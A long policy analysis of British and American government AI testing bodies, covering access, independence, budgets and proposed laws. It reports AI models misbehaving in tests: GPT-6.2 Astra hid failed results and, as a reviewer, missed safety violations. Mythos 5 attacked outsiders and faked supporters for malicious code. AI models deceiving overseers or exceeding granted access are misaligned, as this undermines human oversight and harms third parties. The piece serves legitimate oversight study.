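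The two figures measure different things. OpenAI's is a value placed on the use of its agents, which may not match the value of what the agents discovered. Anthropic's depends on what counts as leading a piece of work, so the size of the increase is open to dispute. But even if Anthropic had overstated AI's share fivefold in August, the true figure would be about 5%, still several times the February level, which makes it hard to dispute that the share rose.

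AISI's measurements support the related claim that models are getting better at acting alone. The length of the hacking tasks that models could complete alone had been doubling every eight months. By February the doubling time was under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still, according to *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026). Doubling every eight months multiplies the length by about 2.8 in a year, while doubling every five months multiplies it by about 5.3. AISI describes the set of tasks behind the estimate as narrow, so the trend may not hold for other kinds of work.

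The directors also argued that oversight was getting weaker, citing AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra. The model hid failed results from reviewers. When it acted as a reviewer, it missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts it read. The share rose to 51% when it could also read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes down as it works. In 85% of runs, it suspected that somebody was examining it.

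The rise from 19% to 51% is the most troubling of these numbers, because companies increasingly rely on AI reviewers and one would expect a reviewer with more information to catch more. Perhaps the written reasoning contained plausible excuses, and the reviewer believed them. Järviniemi and colleagues had warned that a model's invalid justifications for its actions could make monitoring harder.

The directors concluded from these points that AI systems could take over more of the development work and speed it up, while people became less able to monitor those systems. "We believe, though remain highly uncertain," they wrote, that on the current course AI's abilities could outpace the ability to oversee and control them, with potentially significant harm. The uncertainty is appropriate, because the argument needs both trends to continue and each rests on a few months of measurements. The argument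 also assumes that better AI will not improve oversight as quickly as it improves everything else. The Astra results support that assumption but cannot settle it.

### Grounds for doubt

Sceptics reasonably question how testers produce their evidence. Constellation Research, a firm of technology analysts, pointed out in *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* that security tests usually prepare a path for an attack. In its view, models do not necessarily go rogue on their own, but they are easy to set up to attack. AISI had asked its agents to hack something, given them internet access and removed their safeguards, so it was not very surprising that they hacked something else.

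This is correct but incomplete, and AISI conceded part of it. The agents stayed within bounds in 112 of the 122 attempts, so the arrangements alone cannot explain the other 10. Mythos 5 invented supporters for its malicious code without being asked to. Ordinary customers also give agents internet access and difficult goals, although they usually cannot switch off the safeguards.

A second doubt is whether the problem will last. Mythos 5 was an outlier and newer models did better, as one would expect if this were an ordinary fault that developers can train away. But the reason they did better is disputed, which makes the improvement hard to rely on. GPT-6 Astra's results also show that a company's newer model can be worse than its older ones.

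The larger gap is between a badly behaved agent and a system that people cannot stop. Mythos 5 used unacceptable means to pursue the goal AISI had given it. There is no sign that it tried to avoid being switched off, and its attack failed because a software maintainer did not accept some code. Someone who thinks people and institutions will keep catching such attempts can accept every measurement in the letter and still reject its conclusion. De Zoete and Burnikell would presumably reply that they were describing a shrinking margin of safety. A maintainer who turns away one suspicious contribution may have more trouble with a thousand better ones.

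Focusing on loss of control can also distract governments from other problems. Lawrence wanted to know what regulators should do about the AI already in use, and ministers who spend time on recursive self-improvement have less time for faulty products or fraud. This worry is weaker than it was in 2023, because the precautions now overlap. Limiting an agent's permissions and monitoring it effectively makes it safer whether the threat is the agent's own behaviour, a hijacker or a thief with a stolen password. Those measures would be worth having even if the directors were wrong about the future. Some other proposals for preventing loss of control, such as halting development, would sacrifice a lot for little benefit if the danger were small.

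### The Prime Minister's response

On Saturday 28 November, the day before the letter's date, Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about what their own research was showing. On Monday he read the directors' conclusion, including the words "highly uncertain", to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question the Prime Minister. He had asked AISI to publish the letter that afternoon.

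His office's announcement, Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), was firmer. In it Burnham warned that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point" and called on other countries to agree on four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks they know of and quick to report incidents.
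3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI serves good ends, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

According to Burnham's own advisers, nobody yet knows how to guarantee what the first guardrail requires. It makes sense as a research aim, or as a condition that a developer would have to meet before going further, but the announcement does not specify which. Companies could start on the second and third immediately by reporting incidents and admitting independent experts, which would also help officials judge whether the first was achievable. The fourth guardrail is too broad to test.

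Burnham wants the guardrails to become a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. AISI is due to publish details of proposed international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. The leaders' summit is in November 2027, and Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait that long to act. At the rate AISI measured in February, the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete alone would more than quadruple by then.

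At home, he announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered AISI's expertise to other countries. Most of the other measures concern defence against cyberattacks. After the DWP attack, Burnham asked for a review of every department's cyber defences. The government also intends to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament in October and would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. The Budget provided new money. These defences are needed, because the NCSC received reports of more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. But the bill's reporting duty would fall on services that are attacked, such as hospitals, rather than on developers whose agents carry out the attacks. Narayan had promised in October to look at how the government could identify serious AI incidents and near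 misses.

### The American accord and the reporting of breaches

The American government also responded to the escapes, but it started with the companies. The six that signed the September safety accord have promised to hire external auditors by the end of the year. Burnham's third guardrail has a similar aim, but it relies on outside experts with a right to check rather than auditors hired by the companies.

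Emil Michael's committee on the Super Intelligence Force is responsible for designing a protocol for reporting breaches. Until the protocol is ready, the closest thing to a common procedure is the ten voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October.

The practices follow the usual order of a security response. An organisation should prepare its technical controls and staff, watch for unexpected activity, and secure the monitors themselves. When something goes wrong, it should preserve the evidence and shut the activity down, then strengthen its containment before letting agents run again. It should also coordinate with those affected, notify the government and share information publicly. AISI's handling of its July incident matches much of this, but its monitoring clearly does not.

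American officials have been more specific than Burnham about what a company should do when an agent escapes, while the British have been more open about why they are worried and want common rules with other governments. That difference would matter in a case like the Medicare breach, where an American company's agents entered an Australian system. A protocol for warning the US government would not by itself ensure that Australia was told. The voluntary practices include coordinating with affected parties, but Australia would depend on the company's willingness to follow them.

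## How independent is the advice, and who gets to read it?

In late November 2026 AISI's directors wrote the Prime Minister an alarming letter, and he asked them to publish it. CAISSI was in no position to do anything similar. It had no permanent director, the administration had asked some of its staff to report to the White House, and it had stopped issuing most of its findings about particular models. Politicians can pressure government testers because they control appointments, and companies can because they supply the models and employ most of the people with the right skills. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the testers have given way unless some results are public.

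### CAISI's changes of director

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI. He was out after four days, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Hansen, of the trade publication MeriTalk, cited a *Washington Post* report that officials asked Burns to resign once the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic was then fighting the administration in court, having refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

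The Commerce Department gave a blander account. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that Burns was still completing the formalities of joining when the department picked somebody else. An official thanked him and said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction. The two accounts differ on whether Burns had started, but neither includes any complaint about his ability.

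The department chose Chris Fall instead. He had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years as a vice-president of MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government. He had no obvious ties to an AI company.

Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. Quartz reported that the Commerce Department gave no reason, but a department official told Axios that Fall was never meant to stay long. Arvind Raman, who became director of NIST on 30 June, had already been considering candidates for several weeks, which fits the official's account. Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cited reports that the White House had "abruptly ousted" both Burns and Fall.

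Raman became acting director while also running NIST. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but in early November it still had not, and he was doing both jobs. An acting director who also has to run NIST is not well placed to refuse a request from the White House.

### Reporting to the White House

In October Reuters relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A senior Commerce official said that about six months earlier Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

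In November, the Associated Press reported that the administration had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. The story, carried by ABC News, cited two former government officials. Critics feared that the White House might politicise decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that the centre's findings might be altered or muted to please the technology industry.

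Nobody has produced an example of an altered finding, but an informal arrangement would make one difficult to find. Suppose CAISI's testers conclude that a model gives real help to an amateur attacker, and a White House official suggests by telephone that "real" is too strong. If the testers agree, the final report will contain the weaker wording and no sign that anybody asked for it.

Others told the Associated Press that moving closer to the President could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June gives this argument some support, because it suggests that advisers who keep their distance may not be consulted. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the government acted, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its technical abilities. But according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the centre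 had little influence on the decision. The decision came out of a contest among people the President listened to, including David Sacks, chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders.

British experience also suggests that testers can work closely with the government without being silenced. Jade Leung worked for AISI and the Prime Minister at the same time, and the institute moved into the department at the centre of government, yet it kept publishing awkward results. But the British government announced Leung's appointment and said whom she reported to. It also matters whom the testers report to. Cairncross was one of the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing in June, so its staff would be reporting to someone who had already restricted them.

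Leaving the centre entirely to the Commerce Department would not make it neutral either. The department's job is to promote economic growth, and it made CAISI "industry's primary point of contact" in the government. Transformer reported that some members of Congress have discussed moving the centre to another department for this reason. A simpler protection would be to write the centre's role into law, which would make it harder for an administration to push it aside.

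### Testers and their former employers

The Civil Service Commission described the people the AI Security Institute (AISI) wants to hire as among the most heavily recruited in their fields. The companies competing to hire them are usually the ones AISI tests. According to AISI, its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Paul Christiano, who also worked at OpenAI and was one of the British taskforce's first advisers, was CAISI's head of AI safety in mid-2026.

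Former employees know how developers build their models and where the weak points are likely to be. They may also own shares in a company they test, trust old colleagues too readily, or hope to go back. A tester who hopes to work at OpenAI next year might unintentionally write a less critical report.

Some of the best-known people in British AI policy have moved from government to industry. Rishi Sunak, who was Prime Minister when Britain founded the institute, became a senior adviser to Anthropic. Matt Clifford, the vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board in 2023, joined Anthropic in 2026 to manage its relations with governments outside North America, including the British government, which tests the company's models.

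### British and American rules on conflicts

The fullest public example of the British rules is the case of Ian Hogarth, an investor who had backed several AI companies before he took charge of the taskforce. The code of conduct for board members of public bodies required him to declare any interest that might conflict with his duties. *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, sets out what he agreed with the department's most senior official.

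Four of Hogarth's investments fell directly within the taskforce's work: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He sold the first three at their value in June 2023, when he became chair, and arranged to make no personal gain from the fourth. If a holding was worth £100,000 in June 2023 and £300,000 when he sold it, he would have received £100,000, so he could not have profited from those shares through anything he did or learned as chair.

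Hogarth also agreed to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and to keep what he learned as chair from his outside businesses. He remained a partner at Plural, a venture capital firm, but took no part in its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the institute's scope. The arrangement depended on his own conduct, because outsiders could not check whether he used what he learned as chair in his other work.

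American law is stricter on paper. Federal officials commit a crime if they work personally and substantially on a particular matter that would affect their own finances, or those of a spouse or minor child, unless they have a waiver or an exemption applies. Ethics regulations also generally bar new officials from matters involving a recent employer for a year, unless their agency gives permission. An official who has to sell shares can often postpone the tax on the profit, which makes public service less costly for someone coming from a start-up.

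Under these rules Burns would probably have had to sell any Anthropic shares or avoid work that affected their value. He would also have needed permission to handle many matters involving the company. That would have been awkward at a centre that tests Anthropic's models, and it would have been a respectable reason for choosing someone else, but the department did not give that reason. If the *Post* was right, the White House objected to Anthropic itself. A rule against hiring from companies the President dislikes would exclude good candidates and would not prevent bias in favour of other companies.

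Both countries have looser rules for people who have left government. Former American officials can never represent a company before the government on a specific matter they personally worked on, such as a contract, and senior ones must wait a year before lobbying their old agency. They can still join a company immediately and advise it privately. Former British ministers must seek official advice on new jobs for two years, but the system relies mainly on their willingness to follow that advice.

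Sunak's case shows how uncertain such advice can be. The UK government's *Advice letter Rishi Sunak senior advisor Anthropic PBC* noted that he had not had access to official information for 14 months and that the Cabinet Office knew of nothing specific that would give Anthropic an unfair advantage, but acknowledged that it would be hard to show that everything he had learned was out of date. Sunak confirmed that he would not advise on specific British policies.

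Clifford's case tested how well recusal can manage a conflict of interest. When he joined Anthropic, he planned to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research with public money. The government had reviewed the arrangement, and he was to withdraw from any ARIA business where a conflict might arise. In a letter published by UK Parliament, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked ministers whether any conflict would be too serious to manage this way. Clifford gave up the ARIA post on 7 September, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026), and The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* noted that the safeguards had lasted five days.

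Onwurah's question applies to AISI too. A chair can stand aside from a few decisions, but a chief scientist who stood aside from everything to do with OpenAI and Google DeepMind would have little left to do. Selling shares and letting others check their work are probably more useful for technical staff than recusal. AISI does not appear to publish declarations like Hogarth's for its researchers, so it is hard to know how far it requires either.

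### AISI's research agreements

AISI's voluntary partnerships with developers include months of joint repair work as well as testing and, with Google DeepMind, joint publications. techUK described such partnerships as a source of access, which the companies can withhold.

AISI does not appear to have published the full text of its research agreements. Such contracts commonly let a company check a draft for confidential information before publication. Outsiders cannot tell whether AISI's partners have that right, how long they can take to review a draft, or whether they can ask AISI to remove a result that is embarrassing but not confidential.

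In the second half of 2026, AISI published damaging findings about Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Neither company would have chosen that publicity, so it seems unlikely that either can veto what AISI publishes. A milder influence is harder to rule out. Researchers who write papers with Google DeepMind's staff one year may have to criticise their co-authors' product the next, and might reasonably prefer to settle a disagreement in private.

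The American centre has become less open about its agreements. On 5 May CAISI announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would submit new models for testing before release. Fall welcomed the arrangement, saying "independent, rigorous measurement science is essential to understanding frontier AI". Later that month the details disappeared from the centre's website, and Quartz reported that officials did not publicly explain why.

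### The halt to CAISI's reports

The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 9 June that CAISI had been told to pause its public reports while the government carried out Executive Order 14409. According to Gizmodo's account, the instruction came as officials grew more worried that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was to keep testing and sharing its results inside the government.

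Rivalry between agencies may also have played a part. The *Journal* described the executive order as a win for Bessent and Cairncross, and some officials thought it gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman replied that carrying out the President's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort", but this did not explain why CAISI had to stop publishing.

The halt was never complete, as the joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July showed, and CAISI has since issued general guidance. But Khanna complained in August that its latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship. Trump's AI Action Plan had told CAISI to study those subjects and publish the results "as appropriate".

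The natural time to end the pause was August, when the White House finished the testing framework that the order required. CBS News found that the framework was still secret in September. In November, five months into the temporary pause, the Associated Press still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research, and there was no public end date.

### What Congress asked

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June to ask that CAISI keep working alongside the other agencies and publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The letter is friendly to the administration, praising the NSA's expertise and acknowledging the danger from foreign spies. Budd argued mainly that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses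 avoid insecure Chinese models, and that open findings help other researchers build better tests.

Five Democratic senators sent a longer list of questions to six senior officials on 3 August. In their letter, U.S. Senate (2026), they asked what standards the government used to restrict a model, which agencies decided, and how a company could challenge the decision with technical evidence. They also asked whether independent experts could take part in the classified benchmarking, and if so, in what capacity and under what legal authority. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

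The senators argued that secrecy was bad for American business because a hospital or an allied government that cannot predict when Washington might withdraw a model has a reason to choose a Chinese one, even if it is less secure. They reported that a Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the government suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This evidence is suggestive, but share prices move for many reasons, and the rise does not show that customers switched.

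Ten days later Khanna gave Lutnick until 1 September to justify the removal of Burns and Fall, the missing website pages and the blocked reports. In November the White House was still not answering the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISI. OpenAI had also asked for the centre to have more money and support. A company that asks for this may trust the centre's work, or it may prefer voluntary testing to regulation.

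### What AISI publishes

The British government's 2023 paper *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* promised "publicly accountable evaluations" of AI systems. It also argued that only governments could test for some dangers, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. The institute has tried to act on both statements since then.

In 2026 AISI published its scores for Mythos Preview, an account of its own failed containment in July, research on how monitoring is becoming harder, and the directors' letter to Burnham. Developers also publish some of its findings. Transformer observed that OpenAI's published notes on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 all list vulnerabilities that AISI discovered, but none from CAISI. Transformer took this as a sign that AISI was better at the work, but CAISI may have reported its discoveries privately. Because CAISI's reports are on hold,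 outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

AISI withholds the details of attacks that still work, and its briefings to ministers are not public. There is also no firm guarantee of its openness. Burnham asked for November's letter to be published, but a prime minister who disliked its contents might not have.

### Secrecy and openness

The strongest reason for secrecy is that attackers can use a tester's report as instructions. Anyone who reads a universal jailbreak can use it, often against more than one company's models. A criminal can use even a bare score to choose which model to pay for. In tests about biological weapons, the questions may be as dangerous as the answers.

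Developers are also likely to share more if they trust the testers to be discreet. Few companies would give testers the access that OpenAI gave in 2025 if every weakness might become public before they had fixed it. The public never learns what was wrong, but it benefits indirectly from a safer product.

However, errors in secret findings can go uncorrected for longer. AISI and Anthropic both published their investigations of the July incident, so outsiders could compare the two. Readers of CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation could also check the Commerce Secretary's commentary against it, which a minister with only a private summary could not have done.

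Openness also lets people judge whether their government deserves trust. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued that the administration's susceptibility to outside interests undermined confidence in its ability to oversee AI risks. Officials who think this criticism is unfair could best answer it by publishing what their testers found and how the government responded.

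Computer security has long dealt with a similar conflict. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the maker privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. The same approach suits many flaws in closed models, and OpenAI and Anthropic followed something like it when they described their work with government testers in 2025. It works badly for open-weight models and agent hijacking, where flaws may never be fully fixed. In those cases testers can still publish how often attacks succeeded without describing the attacks.

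Governments have good reason to withhold particular attacks, dangerous biological details and classified intelligence, but little reason to stop publishing reports on models altogether. It would also help if CAISI published a short summary of every test by a fixed deadline, say within 90 days of a model's release, because anyone could then notice if an official had withheld a result.

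## What access, money and legal powers do the advisers have?

Neither AISI nor CAISSI can require a company to hand over a model. Both rely on voluntary agreements, and in September 2026 AISI temporarily lost early access to new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISSI is closer to the companies and to the White House, but it has about an eighth of AISI's budget.

### Seventeen days without early access

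AISI depends on the companies' goodwill, and changing that would take legislation, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri pointed out in November. In early September that year, Anthropic had chosen not to submit Mythos 5.1 to AISI for testing before release. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time AISI had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that there were fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier models in future.

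Two weeks later the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to a *Politico* report cited in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). A senior official justified the request by saying that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models.

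| Model | Release | AISI's access before release |
|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 | Late 2024 | Tested both with the American institute |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Tested the safeguards |
| Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | None |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September 2026 | White House asked the companies to wait for American tests |

The administration dropped its request in October, according to a *Telegraph* report carried by The Straits Times in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri counted 17 days between the first report of the hold and the return of access. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had lobbied for the change. Stan (2026) reported in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that he was "very confident" Britain would be able to test the latest models,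 but that he added that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The American centre has had less trouble getting access. Axios reports that by May 2026 it had added three more developers and updated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. But it cannot require developers to give it access either, and the White House's review process covers only closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). Testers can download an open model without permission once it is released, but by then it is available to everyone.

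American officials can also put pressure on companies in ways that British officials cannot. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) described a shift of power from the companies to the government after the restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models that summer. But fear of government pressure may not fully explain OpenAI's cooperation. A source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) said the company had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The power to apply this pressure belongs to the White House and the Commerce Department's leaders, and CAISSI benefits only when they involve it.

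### Three levels of access

AISI could still test the September models once they were on sale, as any customer could. But a customer sees only what the finished product does. If the product refuses to help design a weapon, the tester cannot tell whether the model is incapable of helping or a safeguard blocked the answer.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, set out what closer access involves and how it could go wrong. They wrote the paper for a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. It draws on three workshops and individual consultations with 39 experts, including AI engineers, red teamers and cybersecurity specialists. The paper uses three levels of access, which Jacob Charnock and colleagues had proposed:

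- **AL1, or black-box access.** The tester can send prompts and read the answers, with only basic documentation.
- **AL2, or grey-box access.** The tester can also see some of the model's workings, such as how likely it considered each possible next word, and may be able to train it further on new examples. The developer supplies more detail about training and safeguards.
- **AL3, or white-box access.** The tester can examine everything, including the weights, the training data and the developer's own test results.

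Closer access generally allows better tests. A tester with AL1 access can try only a limited number of prompts and may misjudge why a model behaved as it did. With AL2 access, the tester can find out whether a little extra training would restore an ability that the safeguards suppress. In 2025 OpenAI gave AISI versions of its models with some protections removed, which went well beyond ordinary black-box access but apparently stopped short of AL3.

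There is no agreed minimum level of access that AI companies should give outside evaluators. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits the companies that sign it to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", but, as Hurel and colleagues noted, people disagree about what counts as sufficient. A company could therefore claim to welcome outside testing while giving testers little more than an ordinary user account.

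### How access can go wrong

Developers have good reason to be careful about giving outsiders access to their models. In February 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers. The full model, including the weights, soon appeared on a public file-sharing network, and Meta could not take it back.

The RUSI paper's main contribution is a matrix that rates how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of security risk. "High" means the access is a main route for the attack, "medium" means it helps considerably, and "low" means it helps only indirectly. These are some of the ratings:

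| What the tester can reach | Theft of the model | Tampering with it | Jailbreaks | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Medium | Not rated | High | Low |
| Internals, read only | High | Not rated | Medium | High |
| Internals, with power to change them | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not rated | Medium | Low | High |
| Computers that run the model | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

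Even black-box access carries some risk of theft, because someone who collects enough of a model's answers can train an imitation on them, a technique called distillation. Hurel and colleagues considered the power to change a model's internals the most dangerous kind of access overall. An intruder who had it could plant a backdoor that would affect every later user.

The ratings do not measure how likely an attack is. Being able to send prompts and read the answers is rated "high" for jailbreaks because a jailbreak needs nothing else. But once a product is on sale, its customers have the same access, so a government tester adds little danger. It also seems odd that changing a model's internals is rated a lower theft risk than reading them. This may be because some developers let outsiders retrain a model without seeing its weights. The paper calls the ratings indicative and acknowledges that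 some of the threats are hypothetical.

Google supported the project, and staff from frontier AI companies took part in the workshops, so developers' worries about theft probably received serious attention. But the paper treats secure access as a way to make fuller testing possible, and it does not recommend denying evaluators access.

### Making access safer

Many of the proposed safeguards are familiar from computer security. A developer can let testers examine the weights inside a sealed computing environment that doesn't allow copying. It can give each tester only the access that a particular test requires, log every session, and make passwords expire automatically when the work ends. Otherwise, a thief could use a forgotten account long after the test.

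Hurel and colleagues assigned most of the technical measures to developers, and most of the procedures and contracts to developers and evaluators jointly. A contract might require the evaluator to pass a security assessment before starting, report any breach, destroy the data afterwards and tell the developer about a dangerous ability within a fixed number of hours. It could also protect the evaluator from punishment for research done in good faith.

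The paper covers private evaluators and independent researchers but leaves out government regulators. AISI and CAISI are none of these, but a password stolen from a civil servant is just as useful to an attacker. A more important gap is that the paper's threat model concentrates on human attackers and human mistakes. Two months after the paper appeared, Mythos 5 used the internet access that AISI had given it to attack outsiders. Sealed environments and session logs would also help against such attacks, but only if someone watched the logs during the test.

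### Money and staff

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News. That puts AISI's budget at around $80 million, or £60 million. Stan, citing Bloomberg, called AISI the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models.

AISI has more than 100 technical staff. The Associated Press story carried by ABC News calls CAISI "tiny" and mentions departures, but doesn't give its staff numbers. If each specialist cost $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, $10 million would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

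The budgets are an imperfect measure of testing capacity. CAISSI can use staff and computers from the NSA and the Energy Department's laboratories without paying for them from its $10 million, while AISI spends part of its money on grants. But borrowed experts have other duties, and CAISSI still needs its own people to build the tests and work with developers.

The gap between AISI's budget and CAISI's is about to widen. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised AISI another £120 million. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* put this at $161 million, enough to fund CAISI for 16 years at its present budget. If the British government spread the money over four years, AISI's annual budget would rise by about half.

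Much of the British package is for other things. Its four security items add up to £415 million:

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | Detecting biological threats and developing treatments |
| AISI | £120 million | Testing, research and technical standards |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Finding weaknesses in infrastructure |
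| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Defending against cyberattacks with AI agents |

AISI's share is 29%, and some of that will pay for research and standards. The biosecurity initiative's new laboratory will also receive up to £200 million in credits to use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. That is more than AISI's new money, and the credits give the government another reason to stay on good terms with both companies, whose models AISI tests.

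More money would not have restored AISI's access in September. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that the institute rely less on early access and do more to support Britain's private testing firms. It could develop Inspect, its free testing software, into an industry standard and help set the requirements for firms that check AI in critical infrastructure. The national accreditation service could then certify those firms. This would give AISI useful work if it lost access again, but private firms would also need developers' permission to test unreleased models.

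### The promised British bill

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. After winning the election, it repeated the aim in vaguer terms in the King's Speech that July. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the Technology Secretary, said legislation would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into a body at arm's length from ministers.

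Two years later the agreements were still voluntary and the institute was still part of a government department. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described a government struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover. Burnham has asked other countries to ensure that independent experts can check how developers manage risk, but he will find it hard to guarantee this in Britain without a law.

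### Proposals in Congress

A law establishing CAISI would protect the centre but would not by itself give it power over companies. The Future of AI Innovation Act, which a Senate committee approved in July 2024, would have given the centre's predecessor a legal basis while keeping its work with developers voluntary. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

Other proposals would make testing compulsory. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a testing programme before deploying a model, or face fines of at least $1 million a day. The Energy Department, not CAISI, would run the programme and could ask for the weights and training data, which amounts to white-box access.

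The Congressional Research Service mentioned two more proposals in July 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would require evaluations of certain models before deployment, but it mainly addresses discrimination rather than hacking or loss of control. A discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act deals more directly with security testing of frontier models. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

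The administration has tried to set requirements without Congress. On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. But the Force has no legal authority of its own, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that did not report an incident.

### Should testing be compulsory?

Under a voluntary system, a developer can refuse the test it most needs, and may gain by refusing. If two companies finish similar models on the same day, and one gives the testers four weeks while the other launches at once, the first loses a month of sales to its rival. A testing law that applied to both would remove that disadvantage.

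Companies may be more candid when they cooperate by choice. OpenAI's work with AISI in 2025 probably went further than any statute would have required, and the company quickly fixed the flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. If a test could lead to a fine, lawyers would want to review each answer, and the company might hand over only what the law required. Voluntary agreements can also change as quickly as the models do, whereas Britain has still not produced a bill after more than two years of trying.

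This is a good argument against putting every detail of testing into law, but a weaker one against a legal minimum. Parliament or Congress could require developers to give notice of a new model and provide secure access to it for a fixed period, and leave deeper cooperation to voluntary agreements. Some companies might then do only the minimum, but AISI did not get even that much for Mythos 5.1, so a legal guarantee would have been an improvement.

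Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company might delay its British launch rather than comply. If the US government told the company not to share the model and the British government told it to share, the company would probably obey the US government, which can shut down its whole business. Even with such a law, Britain would therefore need an understanding with the United States.

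Legislators would also have to decide when the duty to share a model begins. AISI warned in October that an unreleased model can do damage inside the company developing it. A law that required sharing only before a public release would not cover a model that its developer kept for internal use.
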